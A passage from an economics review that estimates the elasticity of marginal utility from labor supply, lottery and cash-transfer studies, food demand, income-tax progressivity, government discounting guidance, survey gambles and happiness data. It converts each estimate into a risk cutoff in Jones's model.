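An economist who wants one number for η could take either γ or 1/ψ from these studies. The last two columns below show what each choice would mean in Jones's model with infinite consumption.

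| Source | γ | 1/ψ | Risk cutoff if η = γ | Risk cutoff if η = 1/ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Yaron, assumed values | 10 | 0.67 | 0.2% | any risk short of certainty |
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics, with Havranek's ψ | 1 | 3 | any risk short of certainty | 2.6% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, finance, with Havranek's ψ | 2 to 7 | 3 | 7.1% to 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Calvet and colleagues, median household | 7.5 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 20% |

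Using γ gives the more cautious answer for the Swedish households but the less cautious one for the corrected estimates from economics journals. Measuring both parameters better would not remove this problem, because a model with one curvature parameter can use only one of them.

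## Labor supply and household spending

People also show how much they value extra money when they decide how long to work and what to buy. Estimates of η from these choices mostly fall between about 0.5 and 2, lower than most estimates from stock prices or saving.

A raise increases what an hour of work earns, which is a reason to work more, but it also makes the worker richer, so each extra dollar matters less. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses the balance between these two effects to estimate η. Suppose someone lives entirely on wages and gets a 1% raise. If they keep the same hours, their consumption rises by 1%, so each dollar is worth about η% less to them. An hour's pay contains 1% more dollars, so its value changes by about (1 − η)%. At η = 1 the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. At η = 4 an hour's pay is worth about 3% less,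 so the worker works less. If η were high, people would work much less as wages rose, and few studies find that they do.

### From hours to η

Most households also have some unearned income, such as interest or a pension. Let w be the hourly wage, l the hours worked and y unearned income, so that consumption is c = y + wl. Assume for now that the value of consumption doesn't depend on how much a person works. People then add hours until the pay for the last one is worth just as much as the leisure they give up:

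w × u′(c) = value of an hour's lost leisure

An extra dollar of unearned income raises consumption by a fraction 1/c, which lowers the value of an hour's pay by a fraction η/c. Now suppose instead that the wage rises by a dollar, while unearned income falls by just enough that the worker could afford only the same consumption at the same hours. The value of an hour's pay then rises by a fraction 1/w. Hours respond in proportion to these changes, so

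(effect of a dollar of unearned income on hours) / (effect of a dollar on the wage) = −η × w/c

Economists usually report both effects as elasticities. The income elasticity, e_y, is the percentage change in hours when unearned income rises by 1%. The compensated wage elasticity, e_w, is the percentage change when the wage rises by 1% and unearned income falls as described above. In these terms,

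η = (1 + wl/y) × (−e_y)/e_w

Chetty takes one pair of elasticities from a review by Richard Blundell and Thomas MaCurdy, which covers 20 estimates for men. On average, e_y is −0.12 and e_w is 0.567. He assumes that unearned income is half of earnings, so wl/y is 2 and η is 3 × 0.12/0.567, or 0.63.

### When work makes consumption more valuable

That example ignores complementarity, the possibility that people value consumption more when they work more. Someone with a job may need a car, work clothes and meals out. A pay rise might then leave hours unchanged even if η is high, because the extra consumption makes work easier to bear.

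To measure complementarity, Chetty considers someone who may lose their job but has full insurance against it. This person would arrange their spending so that an extra dollar was worth the same with or without the job. If work had no effect on the value of consumption, they would spend the same amount either way. If they chose to spend less when out of work, the size of the drop would measure complementarity. Let k be the percentage by which they would cut consumption for each 1% fall in hours. The corrected formula is

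η = (1 + wl/y) × (−e_y)/e_w ÷ [1 − (1 + y/(wl)) × k]

Real insurance is incomplete, so people who lose their jobs cut spending partly because they are short of money. The observed drop therefore overstates k, which makes η too high. Studies that Chetty cites find that consumption falls by less than 10% after job loss, and not at all among people who had savings to draw on. Food consumption falls by about 11% when someone develops a long-term disability, and spending falls by less than 15% at retirement. From this evidence, Chetty sets an upper limit of 0.15 on k. At that limit, η in the Blundell and MaCurdy example rises from 0.63 to 0.82.

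A high η would require far more complementarity than this. If unearned income is half of earnings and hours don't respond to wages, the formula gives an η of 1.5 with no complementarity and 1.94 at Chetty's limit. Under the same formula, an η of 4 would require a k of 0.42, and an η of 10 would require 0.57. At either value of k, a fully insured person would choose to cut their consumption by roughly half on losing their job.

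### Chetty's 33 estimates

Chetty applied the formula to 33 sets of elasticities from studies of tax reforms, lottery winners, retirement rules, workers' careers and differences between countries. The average η is 0.71 without complementarity and 0.97 at the upper limit of complementarity. Estimates of how strongly people respond to wages vary widely across the studies, but η depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. Chetty calculates that, with a plausible amount of complementarity, η could exceed 2 only if wage rises reduced work more than any of the studies found.

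Twenty of the 33 estimates come from the Blundell and MaCurdy review, and Chetty includes them as a single average with a weight of 20. Counting that average once gives means of 0.82 and 1.18, which Chetty does not report. Both means are still near 1, but there is less evidence than 33 separate estimates would provide.

The upper bound of 2 is less secure than the mean. Two of Chetty's estimates, both from comparisons of Europe and the United States, reach 2.25 and 2.30 at his limit for complementarity. They also rely on a wage elasticity that understates how much hours have fallen. Over the twentieth century, American hours fell by 25% while real wages rose about eightfold. Chetty converts this into an elasticity of −0.035, which matches dividing the 25% fall by a 700% rise, and doubles it to −0.07 in case work has become less tiring. But with an elasticity of −0.07, an eightfold rise in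 wages would reduce hours by only 14%, and matching the 25% fall requires −0.14.

Putting −0.14 into Chetty's formula raises the estimates to about 2 without complementarity and 2.6 with it. These corrected figures, which are not Chetty's, are probably too high, because the formula attributes the whole fall in hours to wages, when income from capital also grew over the century and gave people another reason to work less.

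### A century of shorter hours

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, study the long decline in hours worked with a model in which consumption and labor income grow together. In data for 25 countries since 1870, hours per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year, enough to halve them in about 150 years. In the United States, however, hours per person have been roughly constant since 1950, because a larger share of Americans took jobs while hours per worker kept falling. An aging population and longer schooling explain little of the decline over the past century.

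With productivity growth of 2% a year, hours fall by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in productivity. If ν (nu) stands for this 0.2, and the value of consumption does not depend on hours, their model implies

η = (1 + ν/f)/(1 − ν)

Here f is the percentage by which people would increase their hours if the wage rose by 1% and the value of a dollar to them stayed the same. η must be above 1/(1 − ν), or 1.25, however large f is. It is 1.5 if f is 1, and 1.75 if f is 0.5. If hours stayed constant, η would be exactly 1, which is one reason why models of the whole economy often use log utility.

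The same model can predict how far hours should have fallen in the United States as wages rose eightfold. These predictions, calculated here with an f of 0.5, are not in Boppart and Krusell's paper. The last column gives the risk cutoff in Jones's model with infinite consumption.

| η | Predicted fall in hours | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 26% | 17% |
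| 2 | 41% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.2% |

Working hours actually fell by 25%, so η = 1.5 fits best. Raising f from 0.25 to 1 would lower the best-fitting η only from about 1.8 to about 1.3. An η of 10, which the British mortgage data imply in the standard model, would have cut a 40-hour week to about 8 hours.

This evidence covers a much larger gain in income than the evidence from stock prices or mortgage choices, so it is more relevant to a 50-fold rise in consumption. It is also harder to interpret, because other things changed over the century. If people work less partly because of labor laws, higher taxes or better entertainment, the table's estimates of η are too high. They are too low if jobs have become more pleasant, because people would have cut their hours further in jobs like those of 1900.

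### Lottery prizes and cash transfers

Lottery prizes allow a cleaner test because they make people richer without changing their wages. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used US tax records for 1999–2016 to compare winners with people who won later. They converted each prize into yearly income by spreading it over the winner's remaining years. For each extra dollar a year, households earned 52 cents less before tax and 42 cents less after tax, which left 58 cents for extra consumption. Golosov and colleagues conclude that earlier US studies substantially underestimated the effect of unearned income, because those studies missed part of the fall in earnings and overstated how much wealth the winners gained.

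Swedish lottery winners responded much less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) estimates that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 and by 4 cents for someone who wins at 60.

Lottery players may differ from other people, a problem researchers can avoid by giving out money at random. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced recipients' work by one to two hours a week, and their partners' work by about as much. They used the time mainly for leisure. Excluding the payments, household income fell by 29 cents for every dollar received. Recipients seem to have saved little of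 the money, so the 29-cent fall is a response to income they were spending at the time.

The next table compares these results by combining each income effect with the wage elasticity of 0.567 and the ratio of unearned income to earnings from Chetty's example. Chetty calculated only the first row.

| Evidence | Earnings lost per extra dollar | η without complementarity | η at Chetty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
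| Chetty, from Blundell and MaCurdy | 24 cents | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Cesarini and colleagues, winners aged 20 | 17 cents | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Vivalt and colleagues, households | 29 cents | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Golosov and colleagues, after tax | 42 cents | 1.10 | 1.42 |

The American lottery evidence raises Chetty's estimate, the Swedish evidence lowers it, and the cash trial leaves it close to 1. All three results depend heavily on the wage elasticity. If people respond only half as strongly to wages, every η in the table doubles, and the American lottery figures become 2.2 and 2.8. Cesarini and colleagues also infer that Swedes respond relatively little to wages, so the Swedish estimate may be too low.

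Other cash trials give no reason to lower the estimate of η much. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 30 randomized US trials and found that payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. If extra money doesn't reduce work at all, η is close to zero. But half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out of the data. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by 3.2 percentage points, which is in line with earlier research. Most of the trials also took place during or soon after the pandemic, when finding work was unusually hard for some people and unusually easy for others.

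### What people buy

Economists can also estimate η from spending on a single good, using a method Ragnar Frisch set out in 1959. When people get richer, they buy more food until the value to them of a little more food has fallen as much as the value of another dollar. Economists can therefore work out how fast extra money loses value from how fast extra food does. They infer the rate for food from how people respond to price changes. If people cut back only slightly when food becomes more expensive, the value of extra food must rise steeply as they eat less.

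Let E be the percentage by which food purchases rise when income rises by 1%, and P the percentage by which they fall when the price of food rises by 1% and people receive enough money to compensate them. If s is the share of total spending that goes on food, Frisch's formula is

η = E × (1 − s × E)/P

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.5, P is 0.3 and food takes up 20% of spending. Then η is 0.5 × 0.9/0.3, or 1.5. The result is typically sensitive to the price response, and a P of 0.4 would lower η to 1.1. Published estimates for Britain and the United States average about 1.2.

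The formula requires separability, meaning that the value of extra food doesn't depend on what else people buy. This is clearly false for beef, because people can switch to chicken. If beef were 1% of spending, with an E of 0.5 and a P of 1, the formula would give an η of only 0.5. The large price response would mostly reflect how easily people can replace beef rather than how fast money loses value. Food as a whole has no close substitute, so researchers usually prefer it. Even so, a household with a better kitchen or more free time may get more out of its groceries. Chetty uses outside evidence to limit the similar problem of complementarity, while demand studies mostly assume separability.

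### Fixed hours and adjustment costs

Few employees can choose their exact hours. Many must either work 40 hours a week or quit, and changing jobs takes time and effort. Chetty replies that such obstacles weaken the responses to wages and to unearned income alike, so the ratio between them should not change. He also estimates η from decisions about whether to work at all, using a version of the formula that assumes isoelastic utility. The average is even lower, at 0.29, or 0.39 with complementarity.

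His first reply holds only if the obstacles affect both responses equally. A large lottery prize can justify quitting a job, while a tax cut worth a few dollars a week may not justify looking for a new one. The measured wage elasticity would then be too low relative to the income effect, and η would come out too high. The opposite error can occur in studies that use income reported to tax authorities. Some of the change in reported income after a tax reform may be tax avoidance, which makes people seem more responsive to wages than they are. The lowest of Chetty's estimates from this kind of data, 0.32, is based on a wage elasticity above 1.

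Smaller prizes also reduce earnings more per dollar won. Golosov and colleagues find that winners of $30,000 to $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 won, while winners of over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. Someone who has already quit work can't cut their earnings further in response to a bigger prize. An average across all winners therefore understates how much a modest gain affects the earnings of people who are still working.

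### Low η and high risk aversion

Chetty's estimates are hard to reconcile with the risk aversion of 3 or more that studies of stock returns often find. Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate γ from ψ, do not remove the conflict. Chetty shows that his bound leaves ψ free but still limits γ for immediately settled gambles over wealth. Under these preferences, a γ of 10 would still require either much sharper cuts in hours or much more complementarity than the evidence supports.

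He concludes that diminishing marginal utility plays only a secondary role in people's dislike of risk, and that expected utility leaves out something important. The missing factor could be spending that people have committed to in advance. If someone with an η of 1 spends half their income on rent and can't move quickly, a 10% loss of income cuts the rest of their spending by 20%, so they are about twice as averse to small gambles as their η implies. The commitment matters much less after a lasting change in income, because they can move. Another possible factor is a dislike of losses compared with what people expected to have, which could make investors demand a high return on stocks even if η is low.

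## Tax progressivity and the values governments use

An income tax is a collective decision about how much people at different incomes should give up. Some economists use it to infer how fast a society thinks an extra dollar loses value as income rises, whereas decisions about work and spending reflect only how people value an extra dollar for themselves. The tax-based estimates of η mostly fall between 1 and 2.

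### Equal sacrifice

The method starts from John Stuart Mill's 1848 principle that taxes should require an equal sacrifice from everyone. Economists usually take this to mean that each person should lose the same amount of utility by paying tax. A dollar is worth less to the rich, so they have to pay more dollars, and η determines how many more.

Let Y be income before tax, T the tax on it and k the sacrifice. Equal sacrifice means that at every income

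u(Y) − u(Y − T) = k

A small raise must therefore leave the sacrifice unchanged. If m is the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar that goes in tax, this requires

u′(Y) = (1 − m) × u′(Y − T)

With isoelastic utility, u′(c) is c^(−η). Writing a for the average tax rate, T/Y, and rearranging gives

(1 − a)^η = 1 − m

η = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a)

Suppose someone earns $100,000, pays $28,000 in tax and would pay 40 cents on the next dollar. The average rate is 28% and the marginal rate is 40%, so η is ln(0.60)/ln(0.72), or about 1.55. With this η, an extra 60 cents is worth as much to someone living on $72,000 as an extra dollar is to someone living on $100,000, which is required for the sacrifice to stay the same as income rises.

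If η is 1, equal sacrifice requires everyone to pay the same share of their income. Any tax that takes a larger share from the rich has a marginal rate above its average rate, so the formula gives an η above 1. Almost every rich country has such a tax. The evidence against log utility from this method therefore reflects little more than the fact that income taxes are progressive.

### Estimates for rich countries and Britain

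*The elasticity of marginal utility of consumption* (Evans, 2005) applied the method to income tax rates in 20 developed countries and found an average η of about 1.4. The estimates ranged from 1 for Ireland to 1.79 for Austria. Evans concluded that the UK Treasury's value of 1 was too low.

In a later, more detailed British study, *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (2018), Groom and Maddison used tax data for nine years between 2000 and 2010. They divided taxpayers into 13 to 17 earnings groups a year, from people barely above the tax-free allowance to those earning £1.94 million, and calculated the marginal and average rates for a single person without children in each group. They included National Insurance, a payroll contribution that now works much like an income tax. Weighting each group by its number of taxpayers gave an η of 1.515, with a standard error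 of 0.047. Leaving out National Insurance raised the estimate to 1.627.

Without the weights, the main estimate falls from 1.515 to 1.274, largely because a few very high earners then count as much as millions of ordinary ones, and the formula gives a lower η at high incomes. Under a flat 30% tax with a $10,000 allowance, for example, it gives an η of 2.2 for someone earning $20,000, 1.4 at $40,000 and 1.01 at $1 million. The allowance matters less as income rises, so the average tax rate approaches the marginal rate and η approaches 1. Any tax with a constant top rate produces this pattern, so it isn't evidence that utility becomes logarithmic at high incomes.

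Equal sacrifice with an η of 1.55 would require far higher taxes at the top. Utility has a ceiling when η is above 1, so losing a fixed amount of utility would reduce even an infinite income to a finite one. If everyone made the same sacrifice as the $100,000 earner in the example, someone earning $10 million would pay 90% of it in tax, and nobody could keep more than about $1.8 million a year. Britain's top income tax rate in the years that Groom and Maddison studied was 40%. The estimate of 1.5 describes the taxes of ordinary earners reasonably well, but it fails at high incomes, where evidence would be most useful for judging large gains in consumption.

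Groom and Maddison also followed the tax on an average production worker from 1948 to 2007 and found an average η of 1.45. After allowing for how slowly tax policy changes, they estimated a long-run value of 1.57, with a much wider 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 2.07. The implied η fell sharply in the years after the Second World War, as the gap between marginal and average tax rates narrowed. The value of money to British workers is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

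Groom and Maddison then compared the tax estimate with British estimates from other methods. Data on consumption and interest rates gave an η of 1.58, and data on insurance spending gave about 2.2. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number, and their pooled estimate was about 1.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.44 to 1.61.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Pooling gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors, and the tax estimate's standard error is less than a quarter of the one for interest rates. By this reckoning, the tax estimate supplies more than three-quarters of the pooled figure. But its standard error reflects only how closely the formula fits the tax tables and leaves out any uncertainty about whether British governments were trying to equalize sacrifice.

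### Preferences or politics

The economists Frank Cowell and Karen Gardiner argue that tax schedules deserve attention because governments must defend them to voters. Freeman and Groom likewise give tax schedules more weight than private choices when setting η for public policy, though they don't take the equal-sacrifice story literally. Tax schedules also reflect governments' need for revenue, concerns about tax avoidance and bargaining with interest groups.

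Work incentives alone can change the η inferred from tax rates a lot. Suppose the government in the earlier example cuts the marginal rate from 40% to 35% to encourage people to work, and adjusts the rest of the schedule to keep the average rate at 28%. The inferred η falls from 1.55 to 1.31, although nobody's view of the value of money has changed. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, this raises the risk cutoff from 15% to 27%.

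The planner in Jones's model would not choose equal sacrifice either. If taxes had no effect on how much people earned, a planner who wanted the highest total utility would tax only the richest, bringing them down to the level of the next richest, and so on until the government had enough revenue. This is true for any η above zero, so an economist could not infer η from the planner's tax schedule. To learn anything about η from taxes, an economist has to assume either a different principle of fairness or a cost of taxing the rich.

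Inverse-optimum studies, which take the second approach, estimate how much less people would earn if taxes were higher. They then calculate how much a government must value an extra dollar for each income group if its existing taxes are the best possible. The resulting weights reflect political influence and views about who deserves help as well as the falling value of money, so they are not estimates of η.

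The weights often differ greatly from an isoelastic curve, on which they would fall steadily with income but never below zero. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, found that French taxes could imply negative weights on the richest taxpayers under plausible assumptions about how people respond to taxes. A government with such weights would be acting as if making these people richer were bad in itself. Bastani and Lundberg found negative weights at the top of the Swedish income distribution throughout their data, especially in the 1970s and 1980s. The weights were high for people without work, small for low earners and highest among workers near the middle. The weight on people without work rose sharply in the 1970s, fell drastically around 1990 and has risen since.

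Diminishing marginal utility cannot explain the bump in the Swedish weights at middle incomes, but politics may, since middle-income voters decide many elections. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman make this political interpretation explicit by applying the method to the detailed tax plans of Dutch parties and deriving a separate set of "political weights" for each party.

Governments also seem to use a different η for people abroad. According to Freeman and Groom, domestic taxes usually imply values between 1 and 2, while foreign aid can imply values below 1. One reason to prefer the aid estimates is that the income gap between rich and poor countries is about as large as the gains in some AI models. But low aid budgets probably reflect how much governments favor their own citizens more than what money is worth to the poor.

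### Official values

British officials use an η of 1 for comparisons over time. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lists three sources for this value, which give 1 (the Treasury's own 2003 guidance), about 1.3 (a happiness study) and 1.5 (Groom and Maddison). It keeps the lowest without explaining why. With the Treasury's other assumptions, an η of 1 gives a discount rate of 3.5%, and an η of 1.5 would raise it to 4.5%.

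HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) uses an elasticity of 1.3 for comparisons between households. At that value, a £1,000 gain counts as about £2,460 if it goes to households with half the national median income, and as about £410 if it goes to households with twice the median. The Treasury attributes the 1.3 to a review of international evidence. It is close to the 1.26 that *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimated from surveys of happiness.

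Freeman and Groom propose that the Treasury use 1.25 for both purposes, as a compromise rather than an estimate. They consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. Groom and Maddison's pooled figure is at the top of that range, but Freeman and Groom are reluctant to adopt it in full because several of its inputs measure private attitudes to risk or saving. In their own survey, the median recommendation was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among experts. A higher η would normally raise the discount rate, but they recommend lowering the standard rate from 3.5% to 3%, mainly because they expect slower growth and add an allowance for economic disasters.

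British guidance already treats extra years of life differently from extra consumption, much as Jones does. The Treasury discounts health benefits at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%, on the grounds that a year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. A health benefit thirty years from now counts for 64% as much as one today, compared with 36% for money. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate but let the monetary value of health rise with income, which could produce almost the same result.

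The United States adopted a value for η in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, and its 2003 version counted a dollar equally no matter who received it. A draft revision in spring 2023 proposed giving more weight to dollars that go to poorer groups. John Q (2023) called the proposal "obscure, but radical" in *Utilitarianism comes to benefit-cost analysis*. The final version, issued that November, let agencies apply such weights with an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one.

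The table shows what these values would imply if a government used them in Jones's model with infinite consumption. It also includes the value of 2 that advisers to the French government recommended in 2005.

| Guidance | η | Status | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury, comparisons over time | 1 | February 2026 guidance | any risk short of certainty |
| Freeman and Groom, both purposes | 1.25 | June 2026 recommendation | 32% |
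| UK Treasury, comparisons between households | 1.3 | February 2026 guidance | 27% |
| US Circular A-4, comparisons between households | 1.4 | in force from 2023 to 2025 | 21% |
| France, comparisons over time | 2 | 2005 recommendation | 7.1% |

The two British values differ by only 0.3, which has little effect on the appraisal of a new railway but a very large effect on the risk cutoff.

The Treasury's sources for η are the same tax, saving and happiness studies that economists already use, so official values are not independent evidence. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating η needs strong assumptions, so governments have to choose their weights by judgment. Officials also choose these values for projects that barely change how rich a country is. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard discount rate for projects that could transform the economy, and recommend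 analyzing the effects on welfare directly. That analysis would still depend on a utility curve, including parts of it that officials did not have in mind when they chose η.

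## Surveys, experiments and reported happiness

Researchers can also estimate these values by asking people directly, but the results depend heavily on the question. Surveys that compare happiness with income give an η of about 1 to 1.3. Questions about rich and poor families give an η between 2 and 3, and gambles over lifetime income give a typical γ of about 5 or more.

### Gambles over lifetime income

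Robert Barsky, Thomas Juster, Miles Kimball and Matthew Shapiro put the best-known gamble to participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey, for *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (1997). In the later wording that Kimball and colleagues used, respondents imagine that they are their family's only earner and that a doctor has told them to move because of allergies. They must choose between two jobs. One guarantees their current income for life, and the other has a 50% chance of doubling their lifetime income and a 50% chance of cutting it by a third. The interviewer then repeats the question with a larger cut for people who chose the risky job and a smaller one for people who refused it.

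Someone with a γ of 2 would find the first two jobs equally good. With present income set to 1, their utility is −1 in the safe job. In the risky job it is either −1/2 or −3/2, which also averages −1. Each answer therefore puts a person's γ within a range:

| Largest cut risked for a 50% chance of doubled income | γ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| a half | below 1 | 9% |
| a third | 1 to 2 | 16% |
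| a fifth | 2 to 3.76 | 16% |
| less than a fifth | above 3.76 | 59% |

People often answer the same question differently the second time. Kimball, Claudia Sahm and Shapiro developed a correction for this, which treats each answer as a person's true γ plus a random error and estimates the size of the errors by comparing two answers from the same person. Kimball and colleagues interviewed their respondents in February 2005 and most of them again in August, and found that errors varied about as much as true attitudes did. The correction matters most for the mean, because errors make a few people look extremely cautious. In their data the median γ is 4.7 and the mean is 6.6. If all the variation in answers were real, their formula would put the mean at about 9.

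Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro found a mean of 8.2, compared with about 12 in the original 1997 study, and attribute part of the difference to wording. In the original question, the safe job was the one people already had, and many people prefer to keep what they have. In the allergy story, the safe job no longer has this advantage because respondents have to move whichever job they choose.

In the 1997 study, people who accepted more risk in the survey were also more likely to smoke, drink, go without insurance and hold stocks, although their answers explained only a small part of these differences. The survey is therefore better evidence of who is more cautious than of the exact level of γ.

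The estimate of γ also changes with the size of the gamble. Kimball and colleagues asked the same people about a job with a 50% chance of raising lifetime income by 20% and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, 10% or 15%. The median γ rose from 4.7 in the first gamble to 12.9. Someone with a γ of 4.7 would risk a cut of up to 16% for an even chance of doubling their income, and a cut of up to 10% for an even chance of a 20% raise. The median respondent would risk only about 5% for that raise.

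Careless answers are an unlikely explanation, since people who were cautious about one gamble were nearly always cautious about the other (the correlation was 0.87 after correcting for errors). The isoelastic formula cannot fit both sets of answers, even though a 20% change in lifetime income is large.

### Why small bets do not measure η

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the problem is much worse for everyday bets. Suppose someone would turn down a bet with equal chances of winning $110 and losing $100, however rich they were. If curvature is the reason, the $110 gain must be worth less to them than the $100 loss, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least 9% over the $210 between the two outcomes.

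The same is true of each further $210, so by the time this person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Further winnings then add almost nothing, and Rabin showed that the person would refuse any bet with a 50% chance of losing $1,000, however much they could win. Many people turn down the first bet but hardly anyone would turn down the second, so something other than the curvature of utility must make people avoid small bets.

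One candidate is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Another is probability weighting, in which people treat unlikely outcomes as more likely than they are and nearly certain ones as less likely. Both belong to prospect theory, a model by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judge gains and losses from a bet separately from the rest of their wealth. One common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

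w(p) = e × p^s / [e × p^s + (1 − p)^s]

Here s is sensitivity to probability and e is general optimism about winning. If both are 1, people use the true probability.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. The averages were 0.68 for s and 0.98 for e. With these values in the formula above, people weigh a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, a 90% chance as if it were 81% and a 99% chance as if it were 96%, while the weight on a 50% chance is almost unchanged.

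Ignoring probability weighting can produce a nonzero γ even when utility is linear. Suppose someone values every dollar of a prize equally, so their true γ is zero, but weights probabilities in this way. They would value a 90% chance of $100 at $81 instead of $90, and an economist who assumed they used the true probability would infer a γ of 0.5. They would value a 10% chance of $100 at $18 instead of $10, and the same economist would infer a γ of −0.3.

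Imai and colleagues find an average curvature of only 0.33 for gains when probability weighting is included. Using this figure as η would be a mistake, because it describes curvature over the prize rather than over a person's total consumption. At 0.33, a 50% chance of $20 is worth about $7. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has an η of 2, the same bet should be worth a quarter of a cent less than its average payoff of $10. For curvature over yearly consumption to explain a value of $7, γ would have to be about 2,500.

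Results also depend on how the experimenter asks. Imai and colleagues find that the measurement method predicts the estimates better than any other feature of a study. People show less curvature when they fill in a list of choices than when they choose between two options at a time, although the studies also differ in other ways. Some economists now think that much of this behavior comes from difficulty with numbers. Ryan Oprea, for example, found that people undervalue and overvalue options in the same pattern when the task is equally complicated but involves no risk.

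Rabin's argument and this evidence rule out both high and low laboratory estimates based on small prizes as measures of η. Estimates from gambles over lifetime income are harder to dismiss, because the stakes are large and probability weighting hardly affects a 50% chance. But loss aversion may still raise these estimates, which would help explain why γ is so much higher for the smaller gamble.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, drop a different assumption, that γ is the same at every level of payoff. They use an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch people each chose 25 times how much to buy of two assets. There were two equally likely outcomes, with a different asset paying out in each, and the prices changed between choices. If asset A costs twice as much as asset B, a person who maximizes expected utility buys amounts that make an extra dollar worth twice as much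 when A pays out as when B does. Someone who buys 10 units of A and 20 of B therefore has an average γ of 1 between payoffs of 10 and 20. Someone who buys 10 of A and 14 of B has an average γ of about 2 between payoffs of 10 and 14. Demuynck and Hjertstrand look for the narrowest range of γ that can account for all of a person's choices.

The width of the range depends on how many mistakes the method allows. When it allows fewer, the upper limit on γ has a median of 1.18 and a mean of 1.45, while the lower limit is zero for more than three-quarters of people. When it allows more, the limits almost meet, at a median of 0.32. Under either setting, the average person must have misjudged prices or probabilities by more than 20% for expected utility to fit. The method shows that low estimates of γ in such experiments do not come from the isoelastic formula. However, it still attributes all caution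 to curvature over experimental payoffs, so Rabin's objection still applies.

### Happiness and income

Happiness surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to choose a gamble. For *The marginal utility of income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used more than 200,000 responses to six surveys covering over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. A typical question asks people how happy they are, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people of the same age, sex, education, marital status and employment status in the same country and year, those with twice the household income reported about 0.4 points more happiness on average.

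To find η, they fitted the equation

reported happiness = a × income^(1−η)/(1−η) + effects of other characteristics

and chose the η that predicted the answers best. The six surveys gave values from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates for men and women, different age groups and different levels of education were also close to this figure. Taken one at a time, however, only two of the six surveys can rule out log utility.

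The estimate describes a fairly narrow range of incomes. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used only people aged 30 to 55 and left out the 5% with the highest incomes and the 5% with the lowest, relative to people with similar characteristics. They suspected that many of these incomes were temporary or misreported, and found no clear relationship between income and happiness in these groups. They also compared people within the same country and year, so their results cannot show whether everyone becomes happier when a whole country gets richer. If part of the benefit of a high income is being better off than the neighbors, general growth will add less happiness than these comparisons suggest.

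The calculation also assumes that reported happiness is linear in utility, so that moving from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9. People may not use the scale this way. In one experiment, people rated noises of different lengths on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings rose too slowly for the longer noises. If happy people similarly squeeze large differences into the top of the scale, utility rises faster with income than their answers suggest, and the true η is lower.

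The size of the error depends on how much income affects happiness. Let b be the number of points that happiness rises when the logarithm of income rises by 1, and let k be the rate at which each further point becomes more valuable. Then

true η = measured η − k × b

Across the six surveys, b averages about 0.6. The true η would be 1 instead of 1.26 only if each point on the scale were worth about 1.5 times as much as the point below it, and it would be 2 only if each point were worth less than a third of the one below. The estimate is therefore robust to moderate distortion.

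Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimate k from how much each person's answers vary from year to year. In German data, the answers of happier people vary less. If this is because they compress the scale, each point is worth about 15% more than the one below. *The marginal utility of income* converts this into a correction of only 0.02, which lowers η to 1.24. But the conversion leaves out a, the multiplier in the happiness equation, so its result depends on the currency in which income is measured. With the study's German values of b, which run from 0.36 to 0.7 depending on the method, the correction is 0.06 to 0.11. A separate test in the same study gives 0.09 for Germany. An η of 1.15 to 1.2 is therefore a better estimate from the German data. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, this raises the risk cutoff from 31% to between 38% and 46%.

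An η of 1.26 could also be too low. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, people choose between a certain level of life satisfaction and a gamble over better and worse levels, and then, as a policymaker, between equal and unequal levels across a population. Their aversion to unequal satisfaction suggests that they value an extra point of satisfaction less when it goes to someone who is already satisfied. A planner who shared that view would use an η above 1.26.

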